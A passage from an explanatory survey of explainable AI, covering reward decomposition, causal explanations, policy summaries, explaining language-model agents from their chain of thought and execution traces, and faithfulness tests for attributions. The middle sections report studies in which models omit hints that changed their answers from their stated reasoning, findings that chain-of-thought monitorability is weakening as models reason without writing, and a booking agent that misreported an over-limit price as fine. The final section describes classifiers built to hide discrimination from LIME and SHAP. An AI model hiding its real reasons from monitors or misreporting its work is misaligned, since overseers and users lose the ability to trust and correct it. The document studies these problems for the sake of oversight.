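An earlier method, HRA, learned each kind of Q-value as if the agent would afterwards do whatever was best for that kind alone. For the robot, the punctuality value could be based on crossing the wet paving fast and the falls value on crossing it slowly, so the total would not match any trip the robot could make. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every value on the assumption that the agent will take the action with the best total. They prove that this method learns the correct value for each kind when the values are stored in a table.

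In one test, an agent trained with HRA stopped just below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed why. HRA had calculated the value for gold as if the agent could still collect gold later, whereas taking the treasure would end the game.

The method also exposed a problem that a developer could not have seen by watching the agents act. Two agents reliably landed a simulated spacecraft, but their decisions depended almost entirely on extra rewards that the designers had added to speed up learning, such as one for being near the landing pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected their decisions, even close to the ground.

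Designers have to divide the reward before training, but there is no obvious way to divide it in a game that rewards only winning. Alabdulkarim and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train an extra model for each source of reward. Participants in their study predicted the agent's actions better with explanations from these models than with other standard types. However, each extra model, much like HRA, estimates value as if the agent will head for that model's source of reward. The value for the stairs therefore reflects how close they are rather than how likely this agent is to fall down them.

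Non-experts may need to see more than the agent's rewards. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people on a simple strategy game. Only the group that saw both heatmaps and bar charts of the separate rewards understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw no explanations.

### Following the chain of causes

The separate rewards show what the robot gains by going outside, but not how going outside leads to those gains. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains actions with a graph of causes and effects. Each node is a quantity, such as the number of soldiers, and each arrow is labelled with the action that makes one quantity affect another. People draw the graph, and a program then estimates the strength of each effect from the steps it recorded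 while the agent was learning.

The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine quantities. Building supply depots allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. The program answers a "why" question by following the chain of effects from the action to the rewards and reporting only the first and last links.

To answer a "why not" question, the model also estimates the conditions in which the other action would have been best, and reports how they differ from the actual ones. Suppose a player asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model estimates that barracks would be the best choice if the agent had three. The answer is therefore that the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings.

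Madumal and colleagues tested this on 120 people in four groups. All the groups watched five clips of the game, and three of them also received explanations. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.9 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.2 |
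| Quantities that the action is likely to increase | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

People given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of quantities (p = 0.034), but people given the detailed version did not. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching.

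The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, good explanations shouldn't have increased people's trust in it.

A causal explanation describes a model of the game, not the calculation inside the agent's network. To check the model, the researchers used it to predict the agent's next action. Its predictions were right up to 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% for a simulated walking robot, so its explanations of the robot's actions would deserve little confidence. People also have to draw the causal graph correctly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a method that learns the graph's arrows from data, but somebody still has to specify the quantities they connect.

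### Summaries of a policy

Someone deciding whether to use an agent at all needs to know how it behaves in general. Watching it for an hour may not help much, since a self-driving car could spend the hour in a traffic jam. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select short clips of the situations in which the agent's choice matters most. They measure the importance of a situation by

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

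the difference between the best and the worst action. VIPER weights its training examples by almost the same quantity.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation, 50 times in the experiments, and picks out the five most important situations. The summary includes a 40-step clip of each, showing what led up to the agent's choice and what followed. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the five clips don't all show the same thing. In an experiment, people chose the better of two agents more often after watching these summaries than after watching random clips.

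However, the most important situations aren't always the most surprising. The robot has only two actions, so the importance of a situation is the size of f. The most important situation is a dry day with a low battery and an urgent parcel, where f is 7 and anyone would expect the robot to take the courtyard. A summary of the five most important situations would leave out both rainy ones with a score of −1. A nurse who watched it would see the robot go out in the rain when the battery was low and the parcel urgent, but wouldn't learn that it needs both conditions to do so.

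People also generalise too readily from what they see. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes an experiment in which people saw how an agent behaved in a wider range of situations. This helped in only one of two tasks, and many participants seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Making people work with the examples may help more. In Narayan's *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), participants corrected wrong demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and explained their reasoning, and the results suggest that this helped them remember the policy.

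### Forecasts and replays

A Q-value also doesn't show when the rewards will come. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) describes how to train an agent to predict the reward at each future step instead of only the total. Adding these predictions still gives the total, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Existing agents for Atari games needed only some retraining to make these predictions, and their performance hardly changed.

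Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, combine such forecasts with separate kinds of reward. Suppose the robot uses 1 point of energy a minute, the courtyard takes three minutes and the corridor takes five. Without discounting, the forecast could be:

| Minute | Courtyard | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | energy −1 | energy −1 |
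| 2 | energy −1, falls −5 | energy −1 |
| 3 | energy −1, punctuality 9 | energy −1 |
| 4 | | energy −1 |
| 5 | | energy −1, punctuality 3 |
| Total | 1 | −2 |

The nurse can now see that the danger comes in the second minute and could ask a porter to walk beside the robot then. But −5 is an average, which could mean a 10% chance of a fall with a penalty of 50 or a 1% chance of a fall with a penalty of 500. A hospital might treat these very differently, so the forecast should also include the probability of a fall.

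These numbers are the agent's own estimates and can be wrong. This is partly an advantage, because a nurse who knows that the paving has frozen since the robot last crossed it can tell from the forecast which number to distrust.

Developers can also examine the training episodes behind an estimate. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (2022) builds explanations from episodes that the agent stored during training, keeping only those that the policy relies on heavily. The robot could replay the rainy trips from which it learned that the courtyard is usually safe. Those trips are better evidence than one that merely looks similar. But Milani and colleagues point out that knowing which influential training examples led to a bad decision doesn't tell developers how to change the training.

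### Groups of agents

Explanations become harder when several agents work together and each has its own policy and sees only part of the situation, because no single agent has a record of the whole plan. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) reconstruct the plan as a diagram of tasks. They draw an arrow from one task to another only if the agents' records show which came first.

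Suppose one hospital robot delivers linen and then helps a second robot move a bed. The second robot charges its battery before moving the bed, and a third mops the corridor. The diagram has arrows from delivering the linen and charging the battery to moving the bed. Mopping has no arrow because no robot recorded whether it happened before or after the bed move.

The program uses diagrams from many simulated runs to answer questions such as "When do the robots move the bed?" It looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the moments when the robots do the task from all others. For the bed, the answer could be that the linen must be delivered, the second robot must be charged, and the corridor "may" need to be mopped. Here "may" means only that the order of the mopping and the move is unknown. The mopping may have nothing to do with the bed, but a nurse could easily read "may"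 as a weak requirement.

Boggess and colleagues applied the method to groups of up to nine agents with 19 tasks. In their user studies, people answered questions about the agents significantly better when they had the diagrams and explanations.

### Showing how a policy has changed

An explanation of a policy, like advice from counterfactuals, can go out of date when developers retrain the agent. People tend to assume that an update is an improvement, especially if they asked for it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested ways to correct this assumption in a study of 280 people. In each of five rounds, participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board, corrected its mistakes, and decided whether to accept an updated policy.

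One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where its members had corrected the agent, while another saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, the first group made the right choice 42% of the time and the second 73%. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking people which kind they liked would not have revealed this difference.

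Retraining raised the constant in the hospital robot's formula from 1 to 2.5, which changed the route only in the two rainy states with a score of −1. A replay of today's trip would therefore show no change, so the nurse needs to see one of those two cases instead.

Choosing the board with the largest difference could make an update look harmful if it helps slightly on most boards but does badly on one. The method also needs an agreed score for comparing the policies, which the experiment had but a hospital may not. It would probably be safer to show several of the cases that changed and how often each occurs.

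## Explaining language-model agents from their stated reasoning and their logs

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. The model reads a task, writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it writes a final reply. The agent produces a lot of text but has no table of Q-values to inspect. People can use that text in three ways to explain what the agent did.

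The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. A self-explanation is an account the model writes afterwards, when asked. The software around the model records the execution trace, which is a log of the agent's steps, tool calls and results.

### A flight change that cost too much

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight from Friday to Saturday, keep an aisle seat and spend at most £60 extra. The log might look like this:

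| Step | Written reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the current booking. | Look up booking | Friday, aisle seat, fare £120 |
| 2 | Look for Saturday flights. | Search flights | Morning £170, evening £210 |
| 3 | The morning flight costs £50 more, which is within the limit. Check the seats. | Check seats, morning | No aisle seat free |
| 4 | Try the evening flight instead. | Check seats, evening | Aisle seat 9C free |
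| 5 | This one has an aisle seat and the price is fine. | Change booking, evening, 9C | Confirmed, £90 charged |

The customer sees the £90 and asks why. The chain of thought suggests that the agent took the evening flight because the morning one had no aisle seat. The agent's own explanation would probably give the same reason in more polite words. That reason is true, but it leaves out the £60 limit.

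The tool results show the agent's mistake. It compared the limit only with the morning fare, not the evening fare, which was £90 above the original fare. No Saturday flight met both conditions, so the agent should have asked the customer which condition to give up.

### Planting a cue

In this log the words "the price is fine" at least give the reader something to check. A chain of thought can also omit the deciding factor altogether. Researchers test for this as follows:

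1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions.
2. Ask them again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
4. Count how many of the written explanations mention the cue.

Like occlusion, the test changes one part of the input and watches the output. It then compares the result with the model's own account.

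Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One cue was a set of worked examples whose right answer was always option A. Such cues lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the team read mentioned the cue.

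Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

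Anthropic also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

An airline could run a similar test on its agent. Suppose two flights meet a customer's request, and the developers run the task 100 times with the label "partner airline" on the evening flight and 100 times without it. The agent picks the evening flight 60 times with the label and 20 times without, so the label accounts for about 40 of the 60 choices. If the agent's stated reasoning mentions the label in only 10 of the labeled runs, it omits the deciding factor in about 30 or more.

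A low score shows that the stated reasoning is incomplete, though the rest of it may still be true. People also select one or two causes when they explain something, as Miller found. But a customer would want to know about the partner airline. The test is also limited to cues that somebody thought to plant.

### Reasoning that the model needs

The best reply to these results is that the hints were too easy. A model can follow "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so it doesn't need its written reasoning to reach the answer, and that reasoning may be little more than a justification. On a hard task, the model may need the text. An ordinary transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

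METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a clue was so complicated that the models had to work it out in writing, their reasoning almost always revealed that they had used it.

A self-explanation has no such role, because the model writes it after the decision. The model can usually draw on the earlier text, but it has no record of the calculations inside the network. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A language model's explanation is new text that may or may not match what happened, unlike MYCIN's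 answers to WHY, which came from its record of the rules it had used.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods, although they accept that this will miss some misbehaviour. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile.

### Models that need less written reasoning

By late 2026 the warning looked justified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests new models before their release. In its technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

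One of these is the need to reason in writing. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without any written working. Earlier models managed problems of up to about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate test on a wider range of tasks, which gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

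OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, finds that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their reasoning, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had found that models had little such control. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

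This weakens the reply about hard tasks, because fewer tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, written when the limit was about three minutes, suggests that three minutes of unwritten reasoning might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, though probably not to plan a long deception. A person can choose between two flights in less than three minutes. A booking agent built on a recent model therefore probably doesn't need its written reasoning for any single step, so an airline shouldn't assume that the reasoning gives the real reasons for a choice.

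Developers may be able to reverse part of the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra round of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor. But a false justification can also predict the answer that follows it, so developers should still test models trained this way with planted cues.

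### Checking each run against a rubric

The tool calls and results in a trace don't depend on the model's account of itself, provided the agent can't edit the log. But a trace can run to hundreds of steps, most of them uneventful.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, GPT-5, to check the traces of an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini that attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks. For each run, GPT-5 marks each of six requirements in a rubric as met or violated. It receives the agent's actions and the tool results but not whether the run succeeded, so the outcome can't influence its marks. The paper then compares the marks for failed and successful runs.

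| Requirement | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Act in line with the request | 63% | 42% |
| Follow a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |
| Choose suitable tools | 26% | 29% |
| Call tools correctly | 32% | 45% |
| Notice errors and recover | 68% | 68% |

Tracking the state means keeping a consistent record of facts such as dates, prices and completed steps. The booking agent violated this requirement at step 5, when it treated the price as settled although the flight had changed. Such violations were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one.

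These figures rest on few runs. They correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. If state tracking were unrelated to success, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test), and this was the largest of six differences. The pattern did not recur in a second set of 33 web-browsing tasks, but the agent solved only two of those, too few for a comparison.

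Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the link is a correlation. Difficult requests might cause both muddled records and failure. Developers can test the cause directly for a single run by restarting the booking agent at step 5 with the evening fare and the £60 limit repeated in the last tool result. If the agent then stops and asks the customer, losing track of the price probably caused the failure.

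### Why attributions didn't locate the failure

Chaduvula and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP. On an ordinary classification task, sorting job advertisements into IT and other jobs, the attributions were fairly stable. When the researchers altered the inputs slightly, the average correlation between the new and original word rankings was 0.86 for a linear model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

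Six yes-or-no values, one per requirement, described each run of the airline agent, and a linear model was fitted to predict success from them. SHAP then ranked acting in line with the request, state tracking and correct tool calls as the most influential. The ranking summarises influence on the linear model's predictions over all the runs, so it can't show where a particular run went wrong.

This result was inevitable because the six values contain no information about steps. It doesn't show that attributions would fail on the agent's full text. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence for that claim, because they applied attributions to an agent's text and could not explain most of the agent's failures.

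### Testing the judge

The judge is also a language model, so its marks can be wrong too. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures this with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each request correctly, and a program then inserts one known fault, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged.

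A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

Even this judge was poor at checking the reply itself, catching only 9 of 50 replies that contained an invented promise. A smaller model given the same instructions flagged every correct run as faulty. The faults were simple and the models fairly small, so these rates may not hold for GPT-5. Still, anyone who uses a judge should first test it on runs with known faults and on the same runs without them.

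### From the log to an account for the customer

A rubric helps developers more than customers. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, aim to produce an explanation for the people who use an agent. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the user's request into separate requirements.
2. At each step, have a language model propose which requirements the agent treats as settled and what evidence the trace contains for each, with references to the exact entries.
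3. Have an ordinary program reject proposals whose references don't exist or are of the wrong type, and label every mismatch between behaviour and evidence.
4. Have a language model turn the resulting report into plain language, using nothing outside the report.

To test the reports, a person analysed 32 traces by hand in the same format. Under a strict criterion, the method reproduced 82% of the entries in these analyses, while a language model that filled in the whole report from a single prompt reproduced 6%.

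The full method's finished explanations were also more faithful. Human evaluators found none of them unfaithful to the raw trace, compared with 46% of the accounts that a language model wrote directly from the trace. An agent that explains itself afterwards also writes its account from a long log, so these results are a further reason for caution about self-explanations. But the 32 traces came from only 12 questions, all of which asked the agent to find information rather than to book or change anything.

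Vineis and colleagues also compared human ratings with a model's. Human raters judged 22% of the accounts written directly from the trace to be good overall, while the model rated 83% as good. A company that relied only on a model's ratings would probably conclude that this simpler method was good enough.

The booking request has three requirements: a Saturday flight, an aisle seat and at most £60 extra. At step 5 the agent treats all three as settled. Tool results support the first two, but the only support for the third is the agent's own remark that the price is fine. If the program doesn't accept this remark as evidence, it correctly labels the requirement "ungrounded". If it does, it labels the requirement "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues count as consistent, so the mistake doesn't appear in the list of mismatches. An unreliable chain of thought can therefore make an explanation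 based on the trace wrong, and developers should give tool results priority wherever they conflict with the chain of thought.

With the correct label, the customer could read: "The agent checked your £60 limit against the morning flight. It then switched to the evening flight to get an aisle seat, but did not check the limit again, and the change cost £90." The customer can use this explanation to ask for a refund, and the airline can add a price check before every booking. The log doesn't show whether the model overlooked the evening fare or gave the seat priority over the budget. The developers would have to rerun the step with changed inputs or look inside the network to find out.

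## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

Rerunning a model with changed inputs is also the usual way to check whether an explanation is true to the model. Reading the explanation shows only whether it is plausible, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 41 measures of explanation quality, treats as a separate criterion. According to the review, few of the measures come with a standard for what counts as a good score.

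The usual definition of faithfulness is hard to test, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) replaces it with two conditions. Attributions must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output responds to a given set of changes to the input, and training must have prepared the model for inputs changed in this way.

### Checking the robot's attributions

The robot can encounter any of its eight states, so only the first condition is in doubt. Shapley values don't meet this condition for the low battery, because its Shapley value is 3 but resetting it lowers the score by 4. The difference of 1 is half of the interaction term 2BU, which the Shapley calculation splits equally between the battery and the parcel.

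Occlusion gives the correct figure of 4, but it fails when the battery and the parcel change together. The table compares the two methods for every combination of resets, with a rise shown as a negative fall.

| Inputs reset | Actual fall in score | Shapley prediction | Occlusion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Battery | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Parcel | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Rain and battery | 0 | −1 | 0 |
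| Rain and parcel | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Battery and parcel | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Occlusion is exactly right in five of the seven cases and Shapley values in only three. But occlusion is off by 2 in the other two, while Shapley values are never off by more than 1. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on whether a developer counts exact predictions or looks at the largest error.

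*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that published faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, reports that two of its faithfulness measures did not correlate with the others. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) finds that such measures can be statistically unreliable and advises against using faithfulness as the only criterion. Developers should at least choose the measure before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever one favours their method.

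### Randomising the weights

A cheap first test is to find out whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed this procedure:

1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue down through the layers until nothing that the network learned is left.
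4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original, for example by comparing how they rank the pixels.

In another version, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. It matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

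Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

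With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible in one example after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by the input. The ranking of pixels stayed similar when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but it changed almost immediately when they included the signs. A heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution can therefore look right even when the network has lost what it learned.

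*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

This test can rule a method out, but passing it is weak evidence that the method's attributions are faithful. Suppose a faulty program swapped the robot's attributions for rain and battery. Its output would still change with the policy's weights, so it would pass the test while wrongly reporting that the low battery, not the rain, kept the robot indoors.

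### Deleting inputs and retraining

A more demanding test is to delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and watch the model's score. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly.

But a photograph with thousands of missing pixels looks unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall because the picture is strange, whatever the deleted pixels contained. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived.

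Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore deletes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and the test images and trains new networks from scratch. If the ranking is good, deleting these pixels should lower the new networks' accuracy more than deleting pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

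Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion, and using SmoothGrad to average heatmaps from noisy copies of the image didn't help. Squaring those heatmaps before averaging them, or measuring how much they vary, worked far better. These two variants seemed to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted scattered pixels.

This result is less damaging to the ordinary methods than it sounds, because ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. If researchers deleted the copyright tags that the earlier classifier used to recognise horses, and then trained a new classifier, it would probably learn to recognise horses in some other way, and its accuracy would hardly fall. A heatmap that had correctly highlighted the tag would then score poorly on ROAR. A similar problem arises when the deleted pixels are scattered, since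 a new network can often recover the missing information from neighbouring pixels.

Other researchers criticised ROAR for filling the gaps with a fixed value. A modified test called ROAD followed in 2022, according to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024). But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both tests, which suggests that a heatmap's score depends partly on how blurred it is.

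A better solution may be to train the original model on inputs with gaps, as the second condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires. Developers can then delete inputs without replacing the model or giving it a kind of input it wasn't trained on. However, they have to plan for this before training, so it can't help with a model that a hospital has already bought.

### Tasks with a known answer

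Researchers can also build a task in which they know which inputs matter. To check their own test, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They then deleted inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

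Several experiments described earlier checked explanations in this way, including those that added captions to photographs and hints to Atari game screens. The planted cue is usually simple and in one place, so a method that finds a caption may still miss a cue spread over the whole image. Researchers also have to confirm that the model uses the cue, because a network can ignore information that its designers meant it to use.

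Nobody knows in advance what a language model's internal features do, but developers can measure a feature's effect by changing it while the model runs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features. SHAP's estimates of each feature's importance had a correlation of only about 0.26 with the measured effects, and they gave no reliable information about whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. Developers who want to know what a feature does should probably change it and measure the effect.

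### Changing the game

Explanations of agents often claim that the agent is following a strategy, such as aiming at something. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked for such claims based on heatmaps. They found 46 in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such claims using Toybox, a set of Atari games whose contents researchers can edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular explanation is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the heatmap highlighted the tunnel. If the explanation were right, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored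 the ball, paddle and bricks together.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The heatmap highlighted the score display, so the agent might have been using the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent played worse to varying degrees, yet the highlighting stayed much the same. The heatmaps also seemed to highlight nearby enemies more strongly, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no such pattern, and moving the enemies made no clear difference to the highlighting.

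Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. This is good advice, though their results cast more doubt on people's interpretations of the heatmaps than on the heatmaps themselves. The Breakout agent may have relied on a gap in one place. In Amidar, changing the score did affect the agent's play, so the heatmap correctly highlighted the score.

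Their method has limits too. It needs a simulator that researchers can edit, and some edits, such as making the score start at 3,000 and count down, create situations that the agent never met in training, much as cutting holes in a photograph creates an unnatural image.

A nurse could run a simple version of this test on the hospital robot. If a low battery was one reason it went out today, it should stay indoors on the next rainy day if its battery is full, even with an urgent parcel. The claim that rain counted against the courtyard is harder to check, because dry weather would have changed only the score, which the nurse can't see, and not the robot's choice. The equivalent test for a language-model agent is to plant a cue and check whether the agent's stated reasoning mentions it.

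### When methods disagree

Developers who try several methods on one decision often get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted it as disagreement when the methods chose different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost none compared the numbers the methods assigned to inputs, because they knew that the methods measure different things.

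The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Their main reasons were that they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer (33% of cases), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that they said LIME and SHAP were better for tables (23%). Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 people who met disagreements at work (86%) used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do. Only the other two suggested measuring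 faithfulness.

Choosing an explanation by intuition means choosing the most plausible one. This is a particularly bad way to find faults, because an explanation that shows the model relying on a copyright tag or on race is likely to be surprising.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. The table shows this for the robot's trip today. "All-zero" means a dry trip with a full battery and a routine parcel.

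| Method | Rain | Low battery | Urgent parcel | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −4 | 4 | 4 | How far does the score fall if only this input goes back to 0? |
| Gradient | −4 | 4 | 4 | How steeply does the score change with a tiny change in this input? |
| LRP, basic rule | −4 | 4 | 4 | How does the score divide up when traced back through this particular network? |
| LIME, default width | −4 | 3.29 | 3.29 | Which linear formula best imitates the score, mainly near today's state? |
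| Shapley values, all-zero baseline | −4 | 3 | 3 | What is this input's average share of the change from the baseline, over all orders? |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | −4 | 3 | 3 | What does this input add along a straight line from the baseline? |
| Shapley values, average baseline | −2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | What is this input's share of the difference from the average state? |
| SARFA | left out | 0.81 | 0.81 | Which inputs favoured this route in particular? |
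| Counterfactual | no change | full battery, or | routine parcel | Which smallest change would have kept the robot indoors? |

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually the wrong question, since each follows from its own assumptions. This is true of the attributions themselves, but a definite question, such as how much a full battery would have lowered the score, has a correct answer, which here is 4. Developers should therefore decide on the question first, then test whether the methods answer it correctly.

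*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may help if training makes the model simpler, because the methods mostly agree about linear models. But two methods can make the same mistake, so agreement is not a test of faithfulness.

### Models that look innocent

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead the person who runs them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company could build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless. The paper's classifiers copied the decisions of models that used only race on two datasets and only gender on a third. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant input first for every person in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool, but in one version it still failed to rank race first for 84% of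 people.

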